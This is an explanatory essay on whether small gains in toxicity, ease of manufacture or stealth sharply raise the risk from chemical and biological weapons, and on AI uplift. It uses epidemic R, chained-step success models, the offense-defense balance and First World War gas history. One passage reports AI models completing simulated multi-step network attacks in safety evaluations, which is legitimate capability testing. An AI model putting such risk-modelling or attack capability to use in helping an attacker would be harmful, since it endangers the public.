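# Capability thresholds in dangerous technologies: when small improvements greatly raise the risk

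## What a capability threshold is and why the question arises

A capability threshold is a level of capability beyond which a small improvement in a technology raises the risk much more than earlier improvements of the same size did. The idea applies to any dangerous technology, but much of the recent argument about it concerns chemical and biological weapons, and the artificial intelligence (AI) systems that might help someone make them. If such a weapon becomes slightly more toxic, easier to make or harder to detect, the risk might rise in proportion, barely change because something else was holding attackers back, or rise sharply.

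Some prominent people fear that AI will cause a jump in the risk of biological attack. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large biological attack. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, feared there was only a "small window" before AI brought a step change in what bioterrorists could do. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), sets these warnings beside the sceptics' case that building, storing and spreading a biological weapon is far harder than most people realise, and that decades of alarm have passed without a major attack. CNAS judged that AI had so far made only a marginal difference. The warnings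 have continued, and in October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic intelligence service MI5, said in his annual threat update that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

A technology that has made little difference so far could be just short of a threshold, or it could be one that will never matter.

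### Hazard, risk and the shape of the rise

Hazard is the harm a thing could do, while risk also depends on how likely that harm is. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A sealed container of nerve agent inside a guarded destruction plant is a very large hazard but a fairly small risk. The distinction is easy to overlook because reports of a new poison or virus usually describe the hazard but not the risk.

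In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) break risk down further by multiplying, for each route to an attack, the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm a success would do. The three kinds of improvement affect these factors differently, so there is no reason to expect one answer for all three. Greater toxicity mainly affects the harm from a success. Easier manufacture affects the chance of success and probably the number of attempts too, because people try things that look feasible. A weapon that is harder to detect is more likely to get through, and may do more harm before anyone responds. Anterola and colleagues tried to apply the formula to biological weapons, but found the evidence too thin to support a figure.

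How risk rises as a capability improves is a separate question from how large the risk is. The word "threshold" has several meanings when applied to this rise, and the example of driving a car shows how they differ.

Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so going from 60 to 70 miles per hour adds nearly twice as much braking distance as going from 30 to 40. This is a steep curve, where the danger rises faster and faster but smoothly, and nobody could identify the speed at which it began. On a wet road, tyres push the water aside up to a certain speed. Slightly above that speed they ride up on the water, and the driver can no longer steer or brake. This is a tipping point, a capability threshold at which the system itself changes behaviour. A speed limit is an example of a written threshold, a line drawn by a government or company that triggers a duty or a penalty when someone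 crosses it. If the limit is 70, a car handles no differently at 71 than at 69, but the driver at 71 is liable to a fine.

A capability threshold can exist without a tipping point. A driver who averages 50 miles per hour might miss the last ferry but catch it at 52, even though the car behaves the same way at both speeds. Speeding up from 40 to 50 would have made no difference. Weapon making has many stages at which a project can fail, and it may contain thresholds of this kind.

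The most troublesome confusion is between a written threshold, which is a line in a policy, and a real one, which is a point where risk jumps. AI companies use the phrase "capability threshold" for the written kind. Under Anthropic's definition, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces, a threshold is "a prespecified level of AI capability" that, when reached, signals a meaningful increase in risk under the existing safeguards and a need for stronger ones. A company may sensibly put this line where it thinks the danger jumps, at a convenient round point on a steep curve, or well short of either to leave a margin for error. Only in the first case would the line be evidence that risk jumps there, and even then it would be evidence of what the company believes.

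### The weapons and the treaties

A chemical weapon is a poison put to hostile use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the international ban on them, sorts the main agents by what they do to the body. Choking agents such as chlorine attack the lungs, blister agents such as sulfur mustard burn the skin and airways, blood agents stop cells from using oxygen, and nerve agents such as sarin overstimulate the nervous system. These agents differ enormously in potency, but none of them multiplies. Once released, a poison thins out, and the number of people it can harm depends on how much there was at the start.

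*Biological weapons and health security threats*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes biological weapons as bacteria, viruses or toxins combined with a means of delivering them. Bacteria and viruses can grow inside a victim, so a small amount can do great damage. Some, such as smallpox, also spread from person to person, though others, such as the anthrax that someone posted to American politicians and journalists in 2001, hardly do. When an agent spreads, the amount released no longer limits the harm, which is the main reason to suspect that biological weapons have a tipping point that chemical weapons lack. Toxins fall between the two because living things produce them, as castor beans produce ricin, but like other poisons they do not reproduce.

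The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, also forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or transfer them. It was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire category of weapons of mass destruction, according to *Biological Weapons Convention* by the United Nations' disarmament office (UNODA). UNODA counts 189 member states, while SIPRI counts 190, after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025. The convention has only 15 articles and set up no inspectorate, but a member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate.

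The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for more oversight. Its members have committed to eliminating their stockpiles, and OPCW's *Our Work* describes a verification regime that monitors the process. Both treaties cover toxins.

Both treaties define banned weapons by purpose rather than by level of toxicity. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that a toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder has it for a purpose the chemical convention permits, and in a type and quantity that fits that purpose. The convention lists particular chemicals for verification, but an unlisted chemical is still a weapon if someone intends it as one. This was shrewd drafting, because it made new poisons illegal as weapons before anyone invented them, and no government can claim that its agent falls just under the line. However, the treaties don't help determine which improvements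 matter most. An inspector can ask what a chemical is for, but judging whether a somewhat more toxic one would make the world much more dangerous is outside the inspector's job.

### Two kinds of AI

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of AI system by what they learn from and whom they might help. Most later writing on AI and biological weapons has used this distinction.

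Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn from huge amounts of text. They can explain a field to an outsider, combine scattered sources and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Sandbrink worried that they would lower the skill needed, so that more people could do what only a few can do now. Biological design tools learn from biological data, such as the sequences and structures of proteins, and predict or design new molecules. Most of their uses are in medicine and basic research. Using them well takes training, so he worried that they might raise the ceiling for specialists, meaning the worst that a capable group could achieve. In Sandbrink's scheme, the two kinds of tool together could let more people reach that higher ceiling. He acknowledged that much of this was speculation in 2023 and called for studies to test it.

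Much the same split came up when the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought together more than 50 experts in Washington in June 2025. The group's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) calls the two effects diffusion and amplification, and adds that a single set of rules for everyone is a poor fit because both occur at once.

The distinction still works well for classifying effects, but less and less well for classifying software. Sandbrink himself expected that language models tuned on biological data might one day become the most powerful design tools, and that design tools might also lower barriers if their designs came to work without laboratory testing. Language models and design tools have already partly merged. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, reports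 that in recent evaluations language-model agents made an initial choice of biological tool and operated it, across several tools. A user who could not have run the specialised software may now be able to ask a chatbot to do it. The practical effect is unclear, and Bengio and colleagues found little research on how much more accessible a chat interface makes such tools.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other resources available, such as a search engine, a textbook or a helpful colleague. A chatbot that recites a fact from an encyclopedia provides information but no uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) uses the word a little differently, for an AI system's ability to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise, but it also stresses that the size of the uplift depends on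 the user. Novice uplift lets people with little training make known weapons, while expert uplift lets specialists make weapons more dangerous than those already known.

Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask sharper questions and notice bad answers. A state programme may gain little relative to what it can already do, but a modest gain could matter more there in absolute terms because the state has the staff and equipment to act on it. An average of a model's "uplift" across all users would hide a threshold that only one of these groups was about to cross.

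People who doubt that advice from an AI system would enable someone to build a weapon usually point to tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. Sandbrink distinguishes three kinds. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as handling a pipette, and a chatbot may provide very little of it. Weak tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments that could be written down but have not been. Communal tacit knowledge is spread across people in different specialities. An AI system might supply much of the last two. The evidence so far is loosely consistent with this. Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists, but mainly in digital tasks and much less in physical ones.

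### Why the shape matters for policy

If risk rises smoothly with capability, each improvement gives some idea of what the next one will do. Governments and companies can spread their effort fairly evenly, tighten safeguards as they learn, and expect the harm from a mistake to be roughly proportional to its size. If risk rises steeply, they still get warning, but have less and less time to act on it.

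If the risk jumps suddenly, there may be no warning in the years beforehand. Safeguards then have to be in place before the evidence that would justify them, and legislatures may be reluctant to act that early. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the evidence dilemma. Acting early risks entrenching rules that do not work, while waiting for proof risks serious harm in the meantime. One response is the if-then commitment, in which a company or government decides in advance what it will do if a stated condition is met. *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026) applies this approach to biological tools. It matches hazardous capabilities and their risk thresholds to policy responses, some of which are preparations to make ahead of time.

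An if-then plan works only if somebody notices in time that the condition has been met. At the 2025 Washington meeting, one participant pointed out that the research then shaping policy had come out in 2024 and had tested AI models from 2022. A three-year lag is a minor problem when risk rises gradually, but near a threshold it could mean that models met the condition before anyone measured it.

A government can also make the opposite mistake and restrict capabilities for fear of a jump in risk that never comes. Many of the capabilities at issue also help people develop drugs and vaccines, so the restrictions would needlessly slow that work. Better disease surveillance and faster emergency response would be worth having however risk rises with capability, and some participants at the meeting called this sort of spending "no-regret". But the case for early restrictions on who may use a model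 or a design tool depends heavily on whether a threshold lies ahead.

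## How a small improvement can cause a large rise in risk

A small improvement in a weapon could matter far more than earlier ones did for four reasons. The weapon might spread by itself. Making it might take many steps that all have to work, so small gains at each step multiply. If it becomes slightly easier to make, many more people might be able to make it. Attackers might also gain faster than defenders. Only self-sustaining spread produces a tipping point in the strict sense, but the other three are easy to mistake for one.

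### Spread that sustains itself

The simplest example is a nuclear chain reaction. An atom that splits releases neutrons, which may split other atoms nearby. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction fades out, and if each causes more than one, it grows by itself. Engineers call the boundary between the two "criticality".

Epidemics have the same boundary. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 0.8, one case leads on average to 0.8 more, those lead to 0.64, and so on. The series adds up to 1/(1 − R), or 5 cases including the first. At R = 0.9, the average outbreak has 10 cases. The average outbreak gets larger as R rises towards 1, but as long as R stays below 1, every outbreak ends on its own.

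Above 1 that formula no longer works, because each round of infection tends to be larger than the one before, and growth stops only when the disease runs short of people to infect. The standard textbook model then gives the share of the population that eventually catches the disease, z, through the final-size equation:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

If each case would infect R others on average in a population with no immunity, and a share z of the population is eventually infected, then each person has on average Rz encounters that would pass on the infection. The chance of escaping all of them is e^(−Rz), so z = 1 − e^(−Rz). About 18% of the population catches the disease at R = 1.1, and about 58% at R = 1.5. The model assumes that people mix evenly, nobody starts out immune and nobody changes their behaviour, so real epidemics usually turn out smaller.

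Equal increases in R can have very different effects. If one infected traveller arrives in a city of a million people, raising R from 0.7 to 0.9 increases the average outbreak from about 3 cases to 10. Raising it from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the average to about 31,000. Even at R = 1.1, a single case has only an 18% chance of starting an epidemic in the simplest version of the model, but an epidemic that does start infects about 176,000 people.

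The share infected rises gradually as R passes 1, and is only about 2% at R = 1.01. R = 1 still counts as a tipping point because the main limit on the damage changes there. Below 1, the size of an outbreak depends on how many cases started it, so twice as many initial infections do twice the harm, while above 1 it depends mostly on how many people live in the city.

R depends on the pathogen, but also on crowding, habits and how many people are already immune, so the same disease can have an R above 1 in one city and below 1 in another. Defenders can also use this threshold, because immunity in a share 1 − 1/R of the population is enough to stop growth. That share is a third at R = 1.5 and two thirds at R = 3.

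An often-cited calculation from the COVID-19 pandemic shows how much transmissibility matters. In December 2020, as a new variant later named Alpha was spreading in Britain, Adam Kucharski, an epidemiologist at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, compared a variant that was 50% more transmissible with one that was 50% more deadly. Reason's *The More Transmissible U.K. COVID-19 Variant* reported the comparison at the time. Kucharski started with 10,000 infected people, an R of 1.1, a death rate of 0.8% and six days between rounds of infection. After a month, or five rounds, this gives 129 deaths. A virus 50% more deadly gives 193, and one 50% more transmissible gives 978.

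A 50% increase in deadliness multiplies total deaths by 1.5 once, while a 50% increase in transmissibility multiplies new infections by 1.5 in every round, so the fifth round has about 7.6 times as many. The rise here is steep but crosses no tipping point, because R was above 1 before the change as well as after it. The effect of a 50% increase depends on where R starts. If R rises from 0.6 to 0.9, outbreaks still die out, but if it rises from 0.8 to 1.2, it crosses the tipping point of 1.

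Changes of this size have happened in the virus that causes COVID-19. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, put Alpha at 50% more transmissible than the original virus and its successor, Delta, at 55% more transmissible than Alpha. Alpha also appears to have been deadlier. An update to Williams's *Data Hint B.1.1.7 Could Be More Deadly Than Thought* describes a study of more than 100,000 people that linked Alpha to a 32 to 104% higher risk of death within 28 days.

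The tipping point also helps explain why two papers caused an international dispute in 2011. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it hardly ever passed from person to person, so its R among humans was far below 1. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature* on whether the virus could become able to spread among mammals. In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details. The following month leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such work, which lasted about a year.

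A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. In March the American board changed its mind after reviewing revised versions, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. The Dutch government made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad. Both papers were out by the end of June. Supporters of publication thought the findings would help countries watch for a natural pandemic, while opponents feared misuse or a laboratory accident. Although the tipping point at an R of 1 is well understood in theory, neither side could say how close H5N1 was to it in people, since nobody can measure that without an outbreak.

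Chemical weapons have no equivalent of the reproduction number, R, and a slightly higher R changes almost nothing for biological agents that barely spread between people. Any thresholds for these weapons must have another cause.

### Chains in which every step has to work

An attack is a project with many steps, and risk analysts treat it as one. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from the same risk formula as Anterola and colleagues, attempts times chance of success times harm, which is common in other dangerous industries. They split the number of attempts into the number of people or groups who might try and how often each tries. The chance of success is a product as well:

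chance of success = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Each p is the chance of getting through one step, given that all the earlier steps worked. Anterola and colleagues use the same structure for biological attacks. The method is new, and its detailed applications so far are to cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, lists work on it among a small number of publications that have become the field's foundation.

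When a task requires several steps to succeed, small improvements at each step multiply. If five independent steps each work half the time, all five succeed 3.1% of the time. If each works 60% of the time, all five succeed 7.8% of the time, so improving every step by a fifth makes overall success about two and a half times as likely. At 70% per step the overall rate is 16.8%, and at 80% it is 32.8%. Each increase is larger than the last, but the curve rises smoothly, with no sudden jump.

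The same arithmetic can also limit the effect of large improvements. Suppose four steps each succeed 90% of the time and the fifth succeeds 1% of the time. The overall chance of success is then 0.66%. Making the first four steps perfect raises it only to 1%, because they had little room to improve. Doubling the fifth step's chance to 2% raises the overall chance to 1.3%. The fifth is the binding step, the one that most limits success.

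This is the main theoretical reason to doubt that better information makes weapons much easier to build. If the limiting step depends on practised laboratory skill, as many specialists believe, then an AI system that explains every other step perfectly would help little. But the argument relies on assumptions that may not hold.

If a step can be completed in any of several independent ways, the chance of completing it is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, with one bracket for each way. Five ways that each have a 1% chance of working give a combined chance of 4.9%, which raises the whole chain's chance of success in the example from 0.66% to 3.2%. Anterola and colleagues point out that assigning a single small probability to such a step understates the risk. Assuming independence overstates it, though, because someone who fails at one method for lack of skill will probably fail at similar ones.

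Skill also links the steps. Imagine that half of all groups are competent and get through each of five steps 90% of the time, while the other half manage only 10%. The average chance at each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 3.1% again. The true average success rate is almost 30%, because the competent half succeeds 59% of the time and the rest hardly ever do. Multiplying averages across a mixed population can therefore understate the chance of success by a factor of almost ten. Murray and colleagues suggest adding skill to the model as a shared cause, and Anterola and colleagues suggest estimating each kind of actor separately.

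A low chance of success per attempt can also add up to a large risk if there are many attempts. At 0.66% each, a hundred independent attempts have a 48% chance of at least one success. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that more people will probably try once success looks more likely, and that their model leaves this out. If the number of attempts rose in proportion to the chance of success, doubling that chance would quadruple the expected harm.

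The most important assumption is that the binding step stays as it is. Improvements to the other steps may seem to have no effect for years, then greatly increase overall success once the binding step improves. If the other four steps each succeed half the time, raising the binding step from 1% to 50% brings overall success to 3.1%. If the other four have meanwhile reached 90% each, the same improvement brings it to 32.8%. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the reassurance as temporary and say it should be rechecked as laboratory automation and biological design tools develop.

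*The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a well-known economic version of this model, in which any of several tasks can ruin a product. The theory is named after the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 because NASA launched it in weather too cold for them. Each worker's skill is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's task, and output depends on all the skills multiplied together. Small differences in skill therefore produce very large differences in output. Leaving aside machinery, workers who are 35% better at each of ten tasks produce about twenty times as much, which was roughly the gap in income per person between the United States and Bangladesh when Kremer wrote.

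In Kremer's theory, employers with skilled workers gain the most from hiring more of them, so skilled people end up working together. If the same is true of groups that attempt to build weapons, that is another reason to expect a few competent groups and many incompetent ones. His model also allows for partial quality, as when a slightly flawed garment still sells at half price. A badly made weapon may likewise still hurt people, so a chain model that includes only complete success leaves out some of the harm.

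In other jobs, which Jones describes in *The O-Ring Sector and the Foolproof Sector*, two mediocre workers do as much as one excellent worker. If the step that limits a weapons project is of this kind, a group can get past it with more people or more attempts, and help that improves skill matters less.

Which steps in the chain an AI system can do may matter as much as how many. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and Immorlica (2026) model firms that hand runs of neighbouring steps to AI. In their model, the gain depends on whether the steps suited to AI are adjacent, and the returns to better AI can fall before they rise. They studied ordinary work, but steady improvement in an AI system could bring similarly uneven gains for weapon makers.

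When causing harm requires a chain of steps, the risk usually rises steeply as capability improves. There is a capability threshold only when one step is close to impossible and the rest are close to certain to succeed. The improvement that gets people through that step then raises the risk far more than any earlier improvement, although the system has not passed a tipping point.

### More people within reach

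Making a task easier also increases the number of people who can do it. If a skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), about 32 people in a million are at least four standard deviations above the average. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ. About 1,350 in a million are at least three standard deviations above the average, and about 22,750 are at least two above it.

Lowering the bar by only a tenth of a standard deviation also makes a difference. Going from 4 to 3.9 raises the number of able people by about half, and going from 2 to 1.9 raises it by about a quarter. The curve is again steep, but the proportional gain shrinks steadily as the bar comes down, with no point where the pattern changes. The exact figures should not be taken too seriously, because nobody has shown that the ability to make weapons follows a bell curve, and training and teamwork let people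 do more than raw talent alone would allow.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of this mechanism. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, a scenario he calls "easy nukes". Governments could have tried to ban physics research or confiscate the materials, but he thinks the secret would have come out anyway, and that many cities would have been destroyed even in the optimistic version of the scenario.

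His broader hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world acquires far stronger policing or global governance. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15% of the world's population dies, or if world output falls by more than half for more than a decade. He claims that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

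Bostrom's scenarios vary both the ease of an attack and the harm it causes. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, terrorism would become more dangerous but most cities would probably survive, so he doubts that this would count as a vulnerable world. It would count if the same effort produced something that could kill billions. His dividing line therefore depends on ease and harm together, and he draws it where the total harm reaches the level he defines as devastation. Risk is rising on both sides of that line, so his vulnerable world is better understood as a very high point on a steep curve than as a tipping point.

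"Easy nukes" also shows that the size of an improvement depends on how we measure it. The discovery is tiny, one clever idea, but it enormously reduces the resources needed to build a nuclear weapon, from those of a great power to those of a student. People who expect a jump in risk are often thinking of the size of the discovery, while people who expect a smooth rise are often thinking of the drop in resources.

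Sceptics object that hardly anyone who could carry out such an attack would want to. Bostrom replies that human motives vary so widely that some fraction of people, which he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would take almost any action, however destructive. He argues that if enough people have the means, some of them will be willing to use them. Whether this reply works depends on how many people have the means and how common the intent is. The table assumes that there are five billion adults, that one in a million would want to carry out a mass killing, and that this intent is equally common among skilled people. The rate of intent is purely illustrative.

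| Skill needed (standard deviations above average) | Able, per million | Able and willing, worldwide | Chance that at least one such person exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 0.16 | 15% |
| 3 | 1,350 | 7 | over 99% |
| 2 | 22,750 | 114 | over 99% |

If a single attack would be catastrophic, the last column matters most, and almost all of its rise comes as the required skill falls from four standard deviations to three. This is a capability threshold without a tipping point, as in the example of the driver who just catches the ferry. If intent is a hundred times rarer, at one person in a hundred million, the chance that at least one such person exists is 0.2%, 7% and 68% at the three levels of skill. The risk still rises sharply, but at a lower level of skill. Nobody can say at what level the rise would occur, because the true rate of intent is unknown.

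Highly trained people may also be less likely to intend harm, because they have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice. If so, the present risk is smaller, but it would rise more steeply as the required skill fell, because the people who became capable would be both more numerous and more likely to want to do harm. An easier task also takes less determination, so someone who would never spend five years on a weapon might spend a weekend on one.

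This mechanism could have a real tipping point if attacks inspired other attacks. Bostrom mentions that after one such attack the idea would be on everyone's mind. If each attack prompted 0.5 more on average, there would be two attacks for every original one, counting the original, by the same formula as for a small outbreak. If each prompted more than one on average, attacks would multiply. Nothing suggests that chemical or biological attacks are anywhere near that point.

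The economist Robin Hanson raised a different objection to the argument in a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He wrote that he had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, bombs, poison, germs or computer hacking. He also warned against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. Hanson is right that the calculation above shows what follows if the bar falls, but provides no evidence that it is falling.

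### When attackers and defenders both improve

The calculations so far have held defences constant, but the technologies that help attackers often help defenders too. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the balance can change as both sides invest more, and that attackers may gain first and defenders later. Writers on military strategy often describe the balance instead as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack to overcome one dollar of defence.

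Their clearest example concerns flaws in software. An attacker wants a flaw that the defender has not found and fixed. If there are N flaws, and the attacker and defender make efforts A and D, measured as the number of flaws each expects to find, then the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

A × (N − D)/N

as long as neither effort is greater than N. Take ten flaws and equal efforts. If each side finds one, the attacker ends up with 0.9 usable flaws on average, because the two have probably found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker has 2.5. If each finds nine, the figure is back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it is zero. The attacker benefits from growth until both sides have found half the flaws, and loses from it after that.

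Half a border wall is nearly useless because an army can march round it, but a complete one may be very hard to get past. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 Germany invaded around the end of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that doubling both countries' resources might well have favoured the French.

They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. A defender who fully covers a point must be able to hold it. The defender must be able to cover every point with enough investment. Lower investment must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. The attack as a whole must succeed if and only if it gets through at one or more points.

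Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If each missile faces one interceptor that hits nine times out of ten, on average one missile in ten gets through, so increasing an attack from ten missiles to a thousand raises the average number of hits from one to a hundred. More interceptors would help only up to a point, because they would get in one another's way before they formed a complete barrier. Growth on both sides therefore continues to favour the attacker.

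Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to later work, and their conditions don't fit such attacks well. Defenders can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone, as long as they protect enough people that each case infects fewer than one other person on average. But a vaccine usually covers one disease, and developing, testing and distributing it takes time. Measures that work against many diseases at once, such as cleaner indoor air and early detection, seem closer to a complete defense.

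Experts tend to think that attackers have the advantage over defenders, but the evidence is thin. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, cite one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) raises the possibility that even a very capable protein model would fail to find cures for toxic agents that someone designed with a weaker one, in which case being ahead in AI would not be enough to protect a country.

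Defenders also have to invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this point about cyberattacks on companies, many of which spend little on security. If only the attacker invests, the later stage that favours defence never arrives. In the ten-flaw example, if the attacker finds nine flaws and the defender finds one, the attacker has about eight left to use.

Speed matters as well as spending. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models computer systems with several layers of defence, each giving the defender a chance to notice an intruder. In this model, a small change in the relative speed of detection and attack has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. This is because an intruder must pass every layer, so the chances of passing each one multiply. An intruder with a 50% chance of passing each of ten layers gets through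 about once in a thousand attempts. If the chance at each layer rises to 60%, the intruder gets through about once in 165.

The risk from falling behind on speed therefore rises along a steep curve. When attackers and defenders both invest more, the risk instead rises to a peak and then declines, which is neither a steep curve nor a tipping point. So the same improvement can raise the risk at one level of investment and reduce it at another. The years around the peak are still dangerous, and they could matter most if AI benefits attackers sooner than defenders.

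### Telling a threshold from a steep curve

Each of these mechanisms can make risk rise rapidly, so a rapid rise is not enough to identify a threshold. A better test is how much the result multiplies with each of several equal increases. In the five-step chain, raising every step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.7, then 0.8 multiplies the whole chain's chance of success by 2.5, then 2.2, then 1.9. These ratios are high but change gradually, as they do on any steep curve. When R goes from 0.7 to 0.9, then 1.1, then 1.3, the average outbreak in the city of a million grows by a factor of 3, then about 3,000, then 6. A ratio so much larger than the ones before and after it is strong evidence of a threshold.

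However, the apparent jump may come from how people measure. Anterola and colleagues describe tests in which AI systems attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed 11 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 in February 2026. Neither finished the attack. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview both averaged about 22 steps. GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10. The average number of steps had been rising for months, but the number of complete attacks stayed at zero until April and then jumped.

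Anterola and colleagues regard the first complete attack as a real qualitative change and propose it as a trigger for stronger safeguards. It is a sensible written threshold because it is easy to check and hard to dispute, but it is weaker evidence of a real threshold. They also report that success rises steadily with the logarithm of the computing budget, with no sign of levelling off, so a system that never completes an attack on one budget might do so on a larger one. Ten failures in ten attempts are also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

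Another useful test is whether anyone could have calculated the critical point in advance. Epidemiologists can show that outbreaks change behaviour at R = 1 without having observed one, and the same value applies to measles, influenza and diseases that do not yet exist. There is no similar way to derive a critical level of skill or a critical chance of success at one step. If the supposed threshold moves whenever someone changes the budget, the pass mark or the assumed rate of intent, it probably results from those choices.

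Finally, testing for a supposed threshold requires observations from both sides of it. Epidemiologists have many such observations. For deliberate biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues find that none of the three factors in the risk formula is based on observed frequencies, so no one can check the model against outcomes. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of attacks in recent years sets an upper limit on the risk so far. It cannot show how the risk would change with capabilities beyond those people have already had. Anyone who predicts a jump in risk should therefore be able to name the quantity that will cross a critical value, and justify that value without relying on the jump having happened.

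## Whether greater toxicity made chemical weapons more dangerous

Greater toxicity is the easiest kind of improvement to check against history, because armies spent decades looking for deadlier gases and recorded much of what happened when they used them. Across thousands of people, deaths rise smoothly as a poison gets stronger. For one person, a poison may do little below a certain dose and kill above it, so a slightly stronger one could turn an illness into a death. But people caught in the same attack receive very different doses, so they don't all cross that threshold at once. The harm doesn't compound either, because a deadlier poison, like the deadlier virus in Kucharski's comparison, multiplies deaths only once.

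### Gases and masks in the First World War

The French army fired tear gas at German troops in August 1914, and Germany tried irritants against the British that October and the Russians the following January. These attacks had little effect. On 22 April 1915, German troops near Ypres in Belgium released chlorine towards French and Algerian soldiers who had no protection. Fitzgerald (2008), in *Chemical Warfare and Medical Response During World War I*, estimates that more than 1,000 died and about 4,000 were wounded. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Poison Gas in World War I* says that few men died, though many were disabled for a time. The French line broke along several kilometres, but the Germans had no large force ready to follow up, and within days both armies were back in fixed positions.

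The British first gave their soldiers cloth pads, and by July a treated hood that covered the whole head. In December 1915 the Germans attacked at Ypres again, this time with phosgene, a deadlier gas. The British had issued an improved helmet just in time, according to *Gas Warfare* (Faith, 2016). A table by Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, lists 69 deaths from that attack. The comparison is imperfect because the two attacks differed in more than the gas. Still, the deadlier gas seems to have killed far fewer people because the soldiers now had protection.

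In 1916 Germany introduced diphosgene, and Britain introduced the small box respirator, a mask that its makers could adapt to new gases. Fitzgerald writes that by the spring of 1917, a chlorine or phosgene attack could still injure many well-equipped troops but usually killed few of them.

Mustard gas, first used in July 1917, was the most effective gas of the war, although it was less deadly than the gases before it. Fitzgerald attributes over 80% of British gas casualties to mustard. Meselson (1991), in *The Myth of Chemical Superweapons*, reports that only 2 to 3% of the British and American soldiers hospitalized with mustard injuries died. Mustard did so much damage because it burned skin as well as lungs, and protective clothing was poor and scarce.

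Germany was the only country with a supply of mustard gas for almost a year. This was the best opportunity for a better gas to produce a sudden jump in military results, but Meselson finds no evident effect on the course of the war. The official British history concluded that gas had "local success, nothing decisive; it made war uncomfortable, to no purpose".

### How many people gas killed

Fitzgerald gives the usual estimate for the whole war of about 1.3 million gas casualties, including roughly 90,000 deaths, so about 7% of gas casualties died. He puts the war's total dead at 9 to 10 million, which means gas caused about 1% of deaths. Other counts differ, so the table adds figures from Spartacus Educational's *Poison Gases in the First World War* and the official British count reported in an encyclopedia article, *The Use of Poison Gases in the First World War*.

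| Who is counted | Gas casualties | Gas deaths | Share who died | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All armies | 1,300,000 | 90,000 | 7% | Fitzgerald |
| All armies | 1,240,000 | 88,500 | 7% | Scientists for Global Responsibility |
| British Empire | 188,706 | 8,109 | 4% | Spartacus Educational |
| British, official count | 180,983 | 6,062 | 3% | *The Use of Poison Gases in the First World War* |

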